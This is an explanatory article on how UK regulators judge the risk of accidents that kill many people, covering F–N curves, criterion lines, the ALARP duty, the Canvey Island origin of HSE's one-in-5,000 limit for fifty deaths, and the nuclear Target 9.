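# Societal risk criteria for accidents killing many people in UK safety regulation

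## Individual risk, societal risk and the F–N curve

Societal risk criteria are numerical guides to how often society can tolerate accidents that kill many people at once. Regulators in the United Kingdom apply them to chemical works, nuclear power stations and other installations where a single failure could kill dozens or thousands. They also use a more familiar criterion, which limits the chance that an installation kills any one person in a given year. They use both because a plant can easily meet this limit and still pose an unusually large danger to a whole town.

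Two bodies do most of this work. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 across much of British industry, and its remit includes the danger that chemical plants and fuel depots pose to people off site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects nuclear sites. HSE's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate did that job until 2011, when ONR took over as an agency of HSE. ONR became an independent body in 2014, so the older documents on nuclear risk are HSE's.

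Under the 1974 Act, whoever creates a risk, usually the operator of the plant, has the duty to control it. The Act doesn't specify a tolerable frequency of disaster, so regulators set the figures they use to judge whether an operator has done enough. The main statement of this approach is HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (R2P2, 2001). HSE presents its numbers there as guidelines to be applied with common sense and warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks.

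### What individual risk leaves out

Individual risk is the chance per year that a hazard kills one identified or typical person. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) describes how analysts calculate it. They list the ways the plant can fail, through human error as well as broken components, and estimate how often each would happen. For each failure they work out how much gas, fuel or radioactivity would escape, where the wind would carry it, and what dose would reach a person at a particular spot, indoors or out. They multiply the frequency of each failure by the chance that it kills that person, then add the results. If a plant's only serious accident has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year and a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone in the nearest house, the individual risk in that house is 1 in 100,000 per year. The person is usually hypothetical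 and, for a nuclear site, might be a child who never leaves the nearest dwelling.

Suppose two plants could each suffer one catastrophic accident, with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, that would kill every neighbour. The first plant has ten neighbours and the second has ten thousand. Every neighbour faces the same individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, so the plants are equally safe by that measure. But the accident at the second plant would kill a thousand times as many people, so that plant causes an average of 0.1 deaths per year, compared with 0.0001 for the first.

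TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a technical failure that kills someone. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the defect causes one death a century. If it sells 10 million, there are 100 deaths a year and the public may well be outraged, although the risk to each owner is the same.

Individual risk does not show whether people die one at a time or many at once. Suppose two plants each have 10,000 neighbours. The first has an accident about once a century that kills ten of them at random. The second has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills them all. In both cases, each neighbour's risk of death is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the average is 0.1 deaths per year. Yet the first town would expect an accident every few generations, while the second would almost certainly never have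 one. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how often accidents of each size happen. This relation between frequency and number of deaths is called societal risk.

Confusing individual risk with societal risk leads to mistakes in plant design. The limit on individual risk applies to each person and does not change with the number of people exposed. Yet Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report a common mistake from their consulting work on process safety, in which an engineer reasons that if the tolerable risk to one person is 1 in 100,000 per year, the tolerable risk to ten people must be 1 in a million. Looking only at total expected deaths can hide a high risk to one person. A plant with a single neighbour, whose chance of death was 1 in 100 per year, would cause 0.01 deaths per year on average. That total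 is a tenth of the figure for the plant with ten thousand neighbours, but the neighbour's risk is a hundred times the most that HSE tolerates for a member of the public.

### Building an F–N curve

An F–N curve shows, for every number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose analysts find three possible accidents at a chemical works. One would kill 2 people and has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year, another would kill 20 and has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, and the worst would kill 200 and has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. Because F includes all accidents with N *or more* deaths, the analysts add up the frequencies starting with the worst accident.

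| Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident, per year | F: frequency of N or more deaths, per year | Contribution to expected deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.00111 | 0.002 |

Only the worst accident kills as many as 200 people, so F(200) is its frequency. The two larger accidents each kill 20 or more, so F(20) is the sum of their frequencies. All three kill at least 2, so F(2) is the sum of all three frequencies, 0.00111 a year, or about once in 900 years. The curve is flat between these values because no accident on the list falls between them. For example, accidents with 50 or more deaths are as frequent as accidents with 200 or more. The curve therefore descends to the right in steps and drops to zero beyond 200 deaths. A full study may have hundreds of accident sequences, and the steps then merge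 into a curve that looks smooth. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal distance multiplies the value by ten, and frequent small accidents fit on the same sheet as rare large ones.

The last column of the table gives expected deaths, the average number of deaths per year over a very long period. Multiplying each accident's frequency by its deaths and adding the results gives 0.006 per year here, or one death every 167 years. HSE's specialists also call this the expectation value or the potential loss of life.

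The curve holds the same number. Adding up F(N) for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives expected deaths exactly:

2 × 0.00111 + 18 × 0.00011 + 180 × 0.00001 = 0.00222 + 0.00198 + 0.0018 = 0.006

The first term covers N = 1 and 2, the second N = 3 to 20, and the third N = 21 to 200. The sum works because the accident with 20 deaths is also an accident with 1 or more, 2 or more, and so on up to 20 or more, so its frequency enters the sum twenty times, once for each person it kills. *Risk Curve*, another chapter of the TU Delft textbook, expresses this as the area under the curve. That holds only on linear scales. On logarithmic scales, the stretch from 20 to 200 deaths is as wide as the stretch from 2 to 20, so readers can't judge expected deaths by eye.

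Expected deaths also equal the sum of the individual risks of everyone exposed. If 1,000 people live around the chemical works, their average individual risk is 6 in a million per year, and if 10,000 do, it is 0.6 in a million. The F–N curve is the same in both cases, so it cannot replace a calculation of individual risk.

A single figure such as 0.006 expected deaths a year is convenient, but an accident that killed 600 people once in 100,000 years would produce it too. In *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*, O'Donnell (2009) compared the measures that HSE was considering for chemical sites. He described the F–N curve as the generally accepted way to present societal risk, and expected deaths as simpler but less informative. *An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* covers a wider choice of about 25 measures of risk to life and property.

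Where accidents are common enough, analysts can draw the curve from records, as in HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, which uses rail, road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001. Records that cover a wide enough area include even quite rare accidents. In its nuclear document, HSE put the worldwide frequency of chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths at about one in four years. A single plant has no such history, so its curve is based on calculated frequencies and partly on engineers' judgement. The curve is least certain at its right-hand end, which covers the accidents that kill the most people.

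Curves from different sources may not be directly comparable because their conventions differ. HSE counts accidents with N or more deaths, while TU Delft plots the probability of *more than* n deaths. For the works above, the value at 20 deaths is 0.00011 on HSE's convention and 0.00001 on TU Delft's, an elevenfold difference.

### Criterion lines

An F–N curve describes a plant without settling whether the plant is safe enough. For that, some regulators and companies draw a criterion line on the same graph and ask whether the curve crosses it. The general form is

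F = C / N^a

C is the highest frequency that the line permits for accidents with one or more deaths, and the exponent a sets how fast the permitted frequency falls as deaths rise. Taking logarithms gives log F = log C − a log N, a straight line with slope −a. With a slope of −1, accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, and with a slope of −2, a hundred times as rare. Some versions also cut the line off, for instance at a number of deaths beyond which no frequency is acceptable.

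The slope can decide the verdict. Here is the chemical works again, against two lines that both start from C = 0.01:

| Deaths (N) | The works: F per year | Permitted, slope −1 | Permitted, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00111 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.00011 | 0.0005 | 0.000025 |
| 200 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.00000025 |

Only these three points need checking, because each step of the curve is flat while the line keeps falling, so the curve is highest relative to the line at the end of a step. The works' frequency is about a fifth of what the shallower line permits at all three points. Under the steeper line, it is within the limit at 2 deaths, but about four times the limit at 20 and forty times at 200.

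TU Delft labels a slope of −1 risk neutral and a slope of −2 risk averse. A line steeper than −1 gives one accident with 1,000 deaths more weight than 1,000 accidents with one death each, and specialists dispute whether that extra weight is justified. The word "neutral" needs some care, because a line of slope −1 allows more expected deaths as the worst possible accident gets larger. A plant exactly on such a line has expected deaths of C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/Nmax) per year, where Nmax is the largest number it could kill. With C = 0.01 and a worst case of 1,000 deaths, this comes to 0.075 per year, and each further tenfold increase in the worst case adds about 0.023. With the same C and a slope of −2, the total stays below 0.017 per year however large the worst accident.

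The value C = 0.01 has a British source. It follows from drawing a line of slope −1 through the one societal figure in R2P2, under which an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if expected more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's inspectors of chemical sites worked with that line. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, places the upper boundary at a potential loss of life of 75,000, which matches the 0.075 above if the unit is deaths per million years. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which govern such sites.)

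Anyone who sets a criterion line must also state what it covers. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, imagines a company that believes it could not survive if accidents killing ten or more people happened more than once in 10 years, or if accidents killing a hundred or more happened more than once in 300 years. A line through those two points has a slope of about −1.5. If the company runs 30 facilities and shares the allowance equally, each facility may have an accident killing ten or more people only once in 300 years, and one killing a hundred or more only once in 9,000 years. HSE applies its own figure to a "single major industrial activity", which can mean everything one company controls within a site boundary, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

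### Three bands and the ALARP duty

British regulators use three bands of risk rather than a single boundary between safe and unsafe plants. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who held the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of individual and social risk from nuclear power. HSE responded in 1988 with Tolerability of Risk, which set out the three-band framework, and in 2001 R2P2 extended it to the other hazards within HSE's remit.

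In the top band, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the bottom band, it is broadly acceptable because people treat risks of that size as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually require further action to reduce it. The tolerable band lies between the two. HSE uses "tolerable" narrowly to mean that people are willing to live with a risk for some benefit, provided that someone keeps it under control and continues to reduce it where possible. A risk can be tolerable in this sense even if some of the people exposed to it have not agreed to it.

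For individual risk, R2P2 puts the boundaries at these chances of death per year:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

These figures are based on risks that people already put up with. When HSE revised its nuclear document in 1992, 1 in 1,000 was about the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots ran higher risks. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home. The upper limits seldom decide a case. HSE says they "rarely bite", and in 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers.

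Most arguments between regulator and operator are about whether a risk in the middle band is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The 1974 Act uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", and HSE applies the same test under either name. HSE summarises the test as two questions for the operator: what more can I do, and why have I not done it?

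Suppose new shut-off valves would last thirty years and halve expected deaths at the chemical works, from 0.006 to 0.003 per year. Over their lifetime they would prevent 0.09 expected deaths. HSE's guidance gives a value of £1.65 million per death prevented for 2008, so the benefit is about £150,000. An operator could not refuse to fit the valves for £200,000 merely because the cost exceeds the benefit. There is no settled rule for when a cost is "grossly" higher. The guidance mentions a suggested upper factor of ten for risks close to the limit, which here would mean spending up to about £1.5 million.

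An operator whose risk falls in the tolerable band must still look for further measures, because being in that band does not by itself make a risk ALARP. Lewis singles out the belief that it does as a misconception. The duty also applies in the bottom band, where the operator must make cheap and obvious improvements.

This scheme is harder to apply to societal risk. R2P2 gives only one point on the upper boundary and none on the lower, so the chemical guidance assumed a lower boundary a hundred times below the upper. The guidance also recorded a policy of not enforcing reductions where the risk was purely societal. However, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that every judgement of gross disproportion should take into account the possibility of many people dying in one accident. The size of a possible disaster could therefore increase the amount an operator had to spend, but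 an F–N curve above the upper boundary would not by itself have led to enforcement.

### Societal risk and societal concerns

HSE also uses a broader term, "societal concerns", for the threat that a hazard poses to public confidence in the institutions that are supposed to control it. HSE lists public outcry, political reaction and loss of trust in the regulator as examples. Such concerns may arise because a hazard frightens people, affects children, or endangers one group while benefiting another. R2P2 treats societal risk as the part of these concerns that comes from many deaths in one event.

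The meaning of "societal risk" has shifted over time. In its nuclear document, HSE used the term for all the consequences of a major accident, including deaths, abandoned land, lost electricity and political shock. It considered combining these into a total "detriment", but conceded that nobody could yet calculate this and instead compared accidents by their frequency and number of deaths. Stanley and colleagues use the term for a single figure, frequency multiplied by deaths. O'Donnell defines it for HSE's later work on chemical sites as the relation between frequency and the number of people in a given population who suffer a specified level of harm from specified hazards. He excludes societal concern, which leaves a quantity that analysts can calculate.

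Concern can be high even where the calculated risk is low. In the late 1990s the average risk to the public from gas in the home was 1 in 1.5 million per year, inside the broadly acceptable band, yet HSE took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants at greater risk. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Deaths in such activities had been rare, and the government normally required licences only for hazards such as explosives, asbestos and nuclear plants, but after a public consultation it introduced licences for providers of adventure activities in April 1996.

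## Canvey Island and the one-in-5,000 limit for fifty deaths

The HSE point, R2P2's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for accidents killing 50 or more people, comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. In the 1970s about 33,000 people lived on Canvey close to large stores of liquefied gas, oil and chemicals. Ministers let the plants keep running after safety improvements, and HSE later treated the remaining risk as the most that society would tolerate. HSE and its advisers have repeated that frequency ever since, but for accidents of three different sizes: more than 1,500 casualties, 500 deaths and 50 deaths.

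### The refinery dispute and the 1978 study

Two oil companies, Occidental and United Refineries, had planning permission to build refineries on the west side of the island. Occidental began construction in 1972, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a reference work on industrial accidents. Work had stopped by 1975, and United Refineries had not begun. Residents already lived near a British Gas terminal for imported liquefied natural gas and two tank farms holding flammable liquids. In *The Oil Refinery fight on Canvey Island in the 1970s*, a campaigner recalls a local count in which 98% opposed the refineries.

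In June 1974 an explosion of cyclohexane destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire and killed 28 people. Companies stored the same chemical on Canvey (Past Tense, *Today in Thames history 1973 Canvey Islanders sail oil armada to Parliament*, 2019). That September Anthony Crosland, the Environment Secretary, announced an inquiry into whether to revoke United Refineries' permission. The inquiry sat in early 1975, and the inspector recommended revocation. One of the inspector's technical assessors also suggested studying all the area's risks together, including the chance that a fire or explosion at one plant would set off another. Ministers put off the refinery decision and ordered the study.

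HSE gave the technical work to the Safety and Reliability Directorate of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority. On 20 June 1978, the day the report was published, the Employment Secretary, Albert Booth, told MPs that the inquiry was the first of its kind in the country and probably in the world (Hansard, 1978). The team had spent two years studying an area nine miles long and up to two and a half miles wide that covered Canvey and the refineries and chemical plants of Thurrock on the mainland. Its members visited each installation, worked out what could go wrong, and estimated how likely each accident was and how many casualties it would cause. HSE had asked them to err on the side of pessimism.

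Sir Bernard Braine, Canvey's MP, went through the findings in a Commons debate that August (Hansard 1978). Burning liquid from a ruptured tank could reach people's homes. A cloud of gas from a plant on land, or from a tanker after a collision in the estuary, could drift towards houses before it ignited. In some weather, a spill of ammonia or a release of hydrogen fluoride from the Thurrock refineries could kill people who did not get away quickly. No company in the area had looked systematically for the few accidents that could hurt people outside its site. The British Gas terminal accounted for about a third of the total risk, and HSE had "serious doubts" about whether so much liquefied gas should stay there.

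HSE wanted higher containment walls around the tank farms, water sprays to dilute any escaping hydrogen fluoride, and strict observance of an 8-knot speed limit for ships. It also wanted British Gas to empty a pipeline of liquefied petroleum gas, which British Gas agreed to do. According to Braine's account of the report, these and other measures would cut the risks by half and probably by three-quarters. On that condition, HSE saw no safety reason to close any existing plant or to refuse permission for the refineries.

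Braine welcomed the improvements but called the conclusion about the refineries "lunatic". About a thousand residents had met the team that wrote the report in June, and Braine told the Prime Minister that the team had completely failed to persuade them. He also objected to the use of an average. HSE had found that people in the area faced three times the risk of people elsewhere in the country, but the area was nine miles long, and Braine guessed that families next to the gas terminal faced something like ten times the risk. Guy Barnett, a junior environment minister, replied that the team had assessed five places on Canvey separately, all fairly close to the installations. In a debate the following March, recorded in Hansard (1979), Braine added that the study had dealt far too lightly with ships carrying dangerous cargoes.

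### The 1981 reassessment and the inquiries

Specialists had criticised both the study's method and the size of the risks it reported. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention*, HSE commissioned further work and published a second report in 1981, with a revised method and "rather lower" risks. In the 1992 edition of its nuclear document, HSE reported that the improvements had reduced the chance of a major accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 per year.

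If the improvements had cut the frequency of such accidents by between a half and three-quarters, it would previously have been between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 1,250 per year. This estimate is rough because the percentages in the 1978 report were for the risks as a whole, and some of the later fall may have come from the new method of calculation rather than from walls and sprays.

Occidental dropped its refinery in 1978 for commercial reasons, when British refineries were running at about two-thirds of capacity. The inquiry into United Refineries' permission reopened in 1980 to consider HSE's findings. Michael Heseltine, by then Environment Secretary, reported the outcome to the Commons in March 1981 (Hansard, 1981). The inspector broadly agreed with HSE about the size of the risks and thought the refinery would add comparatively little to them. But he judged it wrong to leave the gas terminal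 so close to people's homes unless a foolproof device could protect them.

That inquiry had not been about the terminal, so Heseltine ordered another and again put off the decision on the refinery. HSE had already served three enforcement notices on the terminal in April 1980. The last required extra precautions at the above-ground methane tanks, and an inspector confirmed in May 1981 that British Gas had complied, according to a written answer in Hansard (1981). The inspector for the new inquiry reported in September 1982, and the Department of the Environment issued its statement on the terminal in May 1983. The existing plants stayed, and neither refinery ever opened. Canvey still has two sites in the higher of the two major-hazard classes, according to Castle Point Borough Council's *Major industrial accidents*.

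### 500 deaths: the 1991 transport study

Canvey became a national standard for judging risk through a study of ports, roads and railways. The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, had asked its Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances to examine the risks of moving such substances in bulk. The committee reported in 1991, and HSE summarised the committee's criteria in 1992 in Appendix 4 of the nuclear document.

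The committee used the 1981 Canvey report to set the limit of tolerable societal risk at 500 deaths with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. It drew a criterion line through that point with a slope of −1, which makes C equal to 500/5,000, or 0.1, and did not steepen the line to reflect aversion to large accidents. A port whose F–N curve rose above this "local intolerability line" would expose its neighbours to more risk than the people of Canvey had to bear.

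A small port could stay well under this line and still be unusually dangerous for the amount of trade it handled. To catch such cases, the committee worked out Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous substances and multiplied it by the other port's tonnage. A port with a fifth of Canvey's tonnage would get a "local scrutiny level" of 500 deaths once in 25,000 years. If its risk came close to that level, the port merited a special study to make sure its operators were taking all reasonably practicable measures. A port with more tonnage than Canvey would have a scrutiny level above the intolerability line, so only the intolerability line would matter.

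The committee calculated a national scrutiny level in the same way, using Britain's whole tonnage, but could not decide whether a risk above that level would be intolerable for the country. It also drew a "negligible" line a thousand times below the local limit.

For road and rail, the committee applied the Canvey line to any one major route, or to the national trade in any one substance. It also added up the road and rail risks for the whole country and compared the totals with both the Canvey line and the national scrutiny level, though HSE's summary says the links with the original benchmark were "rather tenuous" by then. The committee found that the risks of moving four representative substances in bulk by road and rail were not intolerable, but that few were negligible.

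On the same graph, HSE plotted a proposal it had made after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, that fires and explosions should breach a platform's temporary refuge less than once in 1,000 years. If a breach is assumed to kill everyone on a platform of 100 people, that limit falls exactly on the Canvey line. HSE warned readers not to make much of the coincidence.

The main text of the 1992 document gives a frequency of 1 in 5,000 for more than 1,500 casualties, but its appendix gives the same frequency for 500 deaths. The two would agree if a third of the casualties died, but HSE does not explain the change in the appendix, and its director general, John Rimington, seems to have understood the figure differently. Connor's *Parliament and Politics*, a newspaper report on the 1992 edition, quotes him as saying that the Canvey accident "would kill 1,500 people", either at once or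 soon afterwards. If he was right, the risk at Canvey was above the line that the committee had derived from it, because that line allows 1,500 deaths only once in 15,000 years.

The Canvey figure also has different meanings in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, HSE compares Canvey with the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE concludes that 1 in 1,000 is perhaps the highest frequency of a major disaster that society will tolerate where it has little choice, and that it should aim for 1 in 5,000 if possible. On this reading, the risk at Canvey after the improvements was comfortably within the limit, whereas in the appendix the Canvey figure is itself the limit.

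### 50 deaths: the wording in R2P2

In R2P2, nine years later, HSE kept Canvey as the reference point and left the frequency unchanged, but reduced the number of deaths to 50. It gave no reason for the reduction where it set out the criterion. It explained that Parliament had discussed the Canvey reports, that ministers had deemed the risk "just tolerable" after the improvements, and that the committee on dangerous substances had since endorsed the limit. However, the limit the committee had endorsed was for 500 deaths.

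| Where the figure appears | Frequency per year | Size of accident |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's nuclear document (1992), main text | 1 in 5,000 | more than 1,500 casualties |
| Transport study (1991), as summarised in Appendix 4 | 1 in 5,000 | 500 deaths |
| R2P2 (2001) | 1 in 5,000 | 50 or more deaths |

Applying the one-in-5,000 frequency to 50 deaths instead of 500 makes the limit much stricter. If an accident killing 500 people was expected at Canvey once in 5,000 years, accidents killing 50 or more were expected at least that often, and more often if any possible accident there would have killed between 50 and 499. So Canvey's risk, which was supposedly just tolerable, would almost certainly have exceeded the limit that HSE based on it.

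There are two plausible reasons for lowering the number, though HSE mentions neither. One is that R2P2 applies the figure to a "single major industrial activity", such as one company's site, whereas the Canvey study covered several companies' plants over nine miles. If ten sites shared the area's allowance equally, each would get a tenth of it, so a line with C = 0.1 would become one with C = 0.01, which passes through the HSE point. But the risk at Canvey was not evenly spread. The gas terminal had about a third of it, and if that share held for the largest accidents, the terminal alone would have been expected to cause 500 deaths about once in 15,000 years, more than three times as often as a line of slope −1 through the HSE point allows.

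The other possible reason is how much choice society has about accepting the risk. In 1992 HSE treated Canvey as a risk that society had little choice but to accept, and remarked that people might reasonably demand a lower risk where they did have a choice. In R2P2 it proposed the HSE point "particularly for accidents where there is some choice whether to accept the hazard". That change would lead to a stricter number, but it would also mean that Canvey was no longer a direct precedent.

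HSE also qualifies the figure by calling it a basic criterion. It says that some of its criteria for accidents with many deaths were under review, and gives the example of a large chemical complex next to a housing estate. The criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations, and HSE warns that they may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. Nuclear sites have their own, stricter figure.

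When HSE advises councils on new housing near a chemical plant, it starts from the individual risk to a hypothetical resident and then considers the size and type of the development. It does not use the limit for fifty deaths, on the grounds that refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making an existing site safer.

### Extending the point to a line

A single point leaves most accidents unregulated. Consider three plants, each with one possible accident:

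| Plant | Deaths | Frequency per year | Against the HSE point | Frequency allowed by a line of slope −1 through the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 in 10,000 | passes | 1 in 6,000 |
| B | 6,000 | 1 in 10,000 | passes | 1 in 600,000 |
| C | 40 | 1 in 100 | passes | 1 in 4,000 |

All three plants meet the point criterion as HSE worded it. Yet plant B could kill a hundred times as many people as plant A with the same frequency, and plant C would be expected to kill 40 people every century. Under the line, A still passes, but B is at sixty times the limit and C at forty times. Limits on individual risk might rule out plant C, but not if it had many neighbours and each accident killed only a few of them.

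R2P2 does not contain the line, but refers readers to another publication for ways of extending the criterion to other numbers of deaths. According to Stanley and colleagues, the version that chemical companies use comes from HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which combined the point with a 1998 report by Ball and Floyd. HSE's policy unit for risk assessment confirmed the slope of −1. The guidance labelled risks above the line "uncomfortably high", a milder term than R2P2's "intolerable".

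The 1991 transport study used the same slope, so the two upper lines are parallel, with the later one ten times lower. The lower lines coincide at C = 0.0001, because the transport committee put its negligible line a thousand times below C = 0.1 and the chemical guidance put its lower boundary a hundred times below C = 0.01.

| Deaths (N) | Upper line, 1991 study | Upper line through the HSE point | Lower line, both schemes |
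|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1,500 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 15 million |

Replacing 500 deaths with 50 therefore narrowed the band between the two lines without moving the lower one. A site expected to have an accident killing 50 or more people once in 1,000 years would have been tolerable under the 1991 standard if its operator had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, but that risk is five times the later limit.

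The slope matters more the further the number of deaths is from 50. If HSE had chosen a slope of −2 through the same point, the limit for 500 deaths would have been 1 in 500,000 per year instead of 1 in 50,000, and the limit for 5 deaths would have been 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 500. The Canvey decision does not favour either slope, because ministers were deciding about one place and not choosing between accidents of different sizes.

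### Can one decision show what society tolerates?

A decision to let a risk continue shows, at most, that the limit is no lower than that risk. To find the limit, HSE would also need a case that ministers refused because the risk was slightly higher.

The nearest candidate for an intolerable risk is Canvey before the improvements. If that risk was intolerable, the rough figures above would put the limit for accidents with more than 1,500 casualties somewhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,250 per year. But operators must make reasonably practicable improvements even when a risk is tolerable, so the demand for improvements does not show that the earlier risk was intolerable. And if continued operation proves that society tolerates a site's risk, then society tolerates more risk than the HSE point allows, since HSE later found that about 50 chemical sites exceeded it.

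It is also doubtful that ministers judged the risk to be "just tolerable" in HSE's sense. HSE wrote that this use of "tolerable" was new when Layfield adopted it in the Sizewell B report in 1986, several years after the Canvey decisions. In 1978 and 1981, ministers spoke instead about whether to close plants, revoke permissions and hold inquiries. The August 1978 debate was on a motion to adjourn, and the March 1981 exchange followed a ministerial statement, so neither required MPs to vote on the risk. The phrase looks like HSE's later interpretation of the ministers' decision.

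The people most at risk did not agree to it. Castle Point's council passed a resolution against any refinery on the island, and the inspector in 1980 thought the gas terminal was in the wrong place. *CANVEY*, a study of how the islanders reacted, notes that many of them saw no benefit for themselves in the industries that endangered them. Much of the benefit went to gas customers elsewhere. A government may be entitled to accept a local risk for the benefit of the whole country. But Heseltine named the public interest in maintaining the gas supply as one of the things at stake, and a plant less useful to the public might not have been allowed the same risk.

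Ministers also did not know the risk precisely. HSE's estimates fell between 1978 and 1981, partly because it had changed its method. If a third study had found that the true frequency was 1 in 50,000, the national limit would, by HSE's reasoning, have become ten times stricter, even though nobody had changed their mind about what was tolerable. Ministers accepted a set of plants with certain safeguards, rather than a particular frequency. The frequency was an estimate for those plants, and Braine thought it left out too much of the danger from shipping.

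Canvey was an unusual place from which to take a national standard. Booth described the area as unique in many respects, and Braine said that nowhere else in Britain did so many people face such a concentration of hazards. A limit drawn from the most extreme case in the country will tend to be lenient towards other places. In 1992 HSE defended the choice by saying that the hazards in the transport study resembled those at Canvey, and that public inquiries, ministers and Parliament had scrutinised the Canvey work extensively. It added that there was little sign of serious challenge, except from industry about cost. These are good reasons to use Canvey for comparison, but they do not show that a risk slightly above Canvey's would have been unacceptable, or give a reason for choosing 50 deaths rather than 500.

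The HSE point has better support from the consultation on R2P2. HSE published a draft in May 1999 and received more than 150 responses, many of them on behalf of several organisations. It reported that most comments were favourable and that respondents had identified no area where the proposed tolerability criteria would cause difficulties. The companies and other bodies that replied therefore seem to have accepted the figure, whatever its connection with Canvey.

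## The nuclear target for accidents causing a hundred or more deaths

Nuclear sites have their own limit on accidents that kill many people, which ONR calls Target 9. It applies to the total frequency of accidents at a site that expose people to radiation and cause 100 or more deaths, either immediate or eventual. It consists of two figures:

| | Frequency per year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safety level (BSL) | 1 in 100,000 | ONR treats a higher risk as unacceptable |
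| Basic safety objective (BSO) | 1 in 10 million | Inspectors do not press for a lower risk |

Both figures appear in ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), a guide for the inspectors who review safety cases, the documents in which operators explain why their plants are safe. The guide has nine numerical targets, most of them for radiation doses or for the risk to one person, and Target 9 is the only one for societal risk. Two of the BSLs, both for doses in normal operation, are also legal limits, but exceeding the BSL in Target 9 is not in itself illegal.

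ONR expects most of the deaths to be from cancer, among very large numbers of people who each received a very low dose. It describes an accident causing 100 deaths as representative and uses it as a proxy for harms the target does not measure, such as contaminated land and cleanup costs.

To compare a site with Target 9, the operator adds up the frequencies of all accidents that could kill 100 or more people. These frequencies usually come from probabilistic safety analysis (PSA), which follows each accident sequence to its outcome. In a simplified example HSE gave in 1992, the pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the reactor then fails to shut down in 1 case out of 100,000, so both failures happen together once in 10 million years. Multiplying in this way can produce a frequency as low as the BSO, which is too low to check by observation. The result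 is wrong if a single cause can disable both systems, and HSE warned readers not to take even a calculated 1 in a million literally.

The weather also affects the total, because the same release might blow out to sea or over a city. Suppose a release has a frequency of 1 in 50,000 per year and would kill 100 or more people in 30% of weather conditions. It adds 6 in a million per year to the site's total, which is within the BSL. If it would kill that many in any weather, it adds 20 in a million per year, which is twice the BSL.

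### From the Layfield inquiry to Target 9

Target 9 dates from 2006, but its two figures are older. After the Sizewell B inquiry, Layfield recommended that the nuclear inspectorate review its assessment principles, and he asked HSE for guidelines on tolerable risk. In the 1988 edition of its nuclear document, HSE proposed that one "considerable accident" in 10,000 years across a whole national programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable.

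Michael Barnes QC then examined that document at the public inquiry into an earlier plan for a Hinkley Point C power station. According to ONR, his 1990 report found that an event causing between one hundred and several hundred deaths, immediate or eventual, should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. ONR now uses this frequency as the BSL.

When HSE revised its document in 1992, it gave up the national limit. It did not know how safe future designs would be, and decisions about new stations would come one at a time, perhaps on proposals from competing companies. It decided instead to limit the risk of a major accident at any one plant, and chose an accident killing between 100 and 1,000 people as its reference point. The range was wide because the death toll would depend on chance factors such as the weather. HSE's calculations also suggested that accidents killing 100 people and those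 killing 1,000 were about equally likely, while much larger ones were far less likely.

The 1992 edition of the assessment principles limited releases rather than deaths. Under principle P44, inspectors considered how often a plant might release specified quantities of two radioactive substances. The inspectorate chose these quantities by how many cancer deaths it expected them to cause. HSE's objective was at most one such "large release" in 10 million years of a reactor's operation, where reasonably practicable. The BSO has the same frequency.

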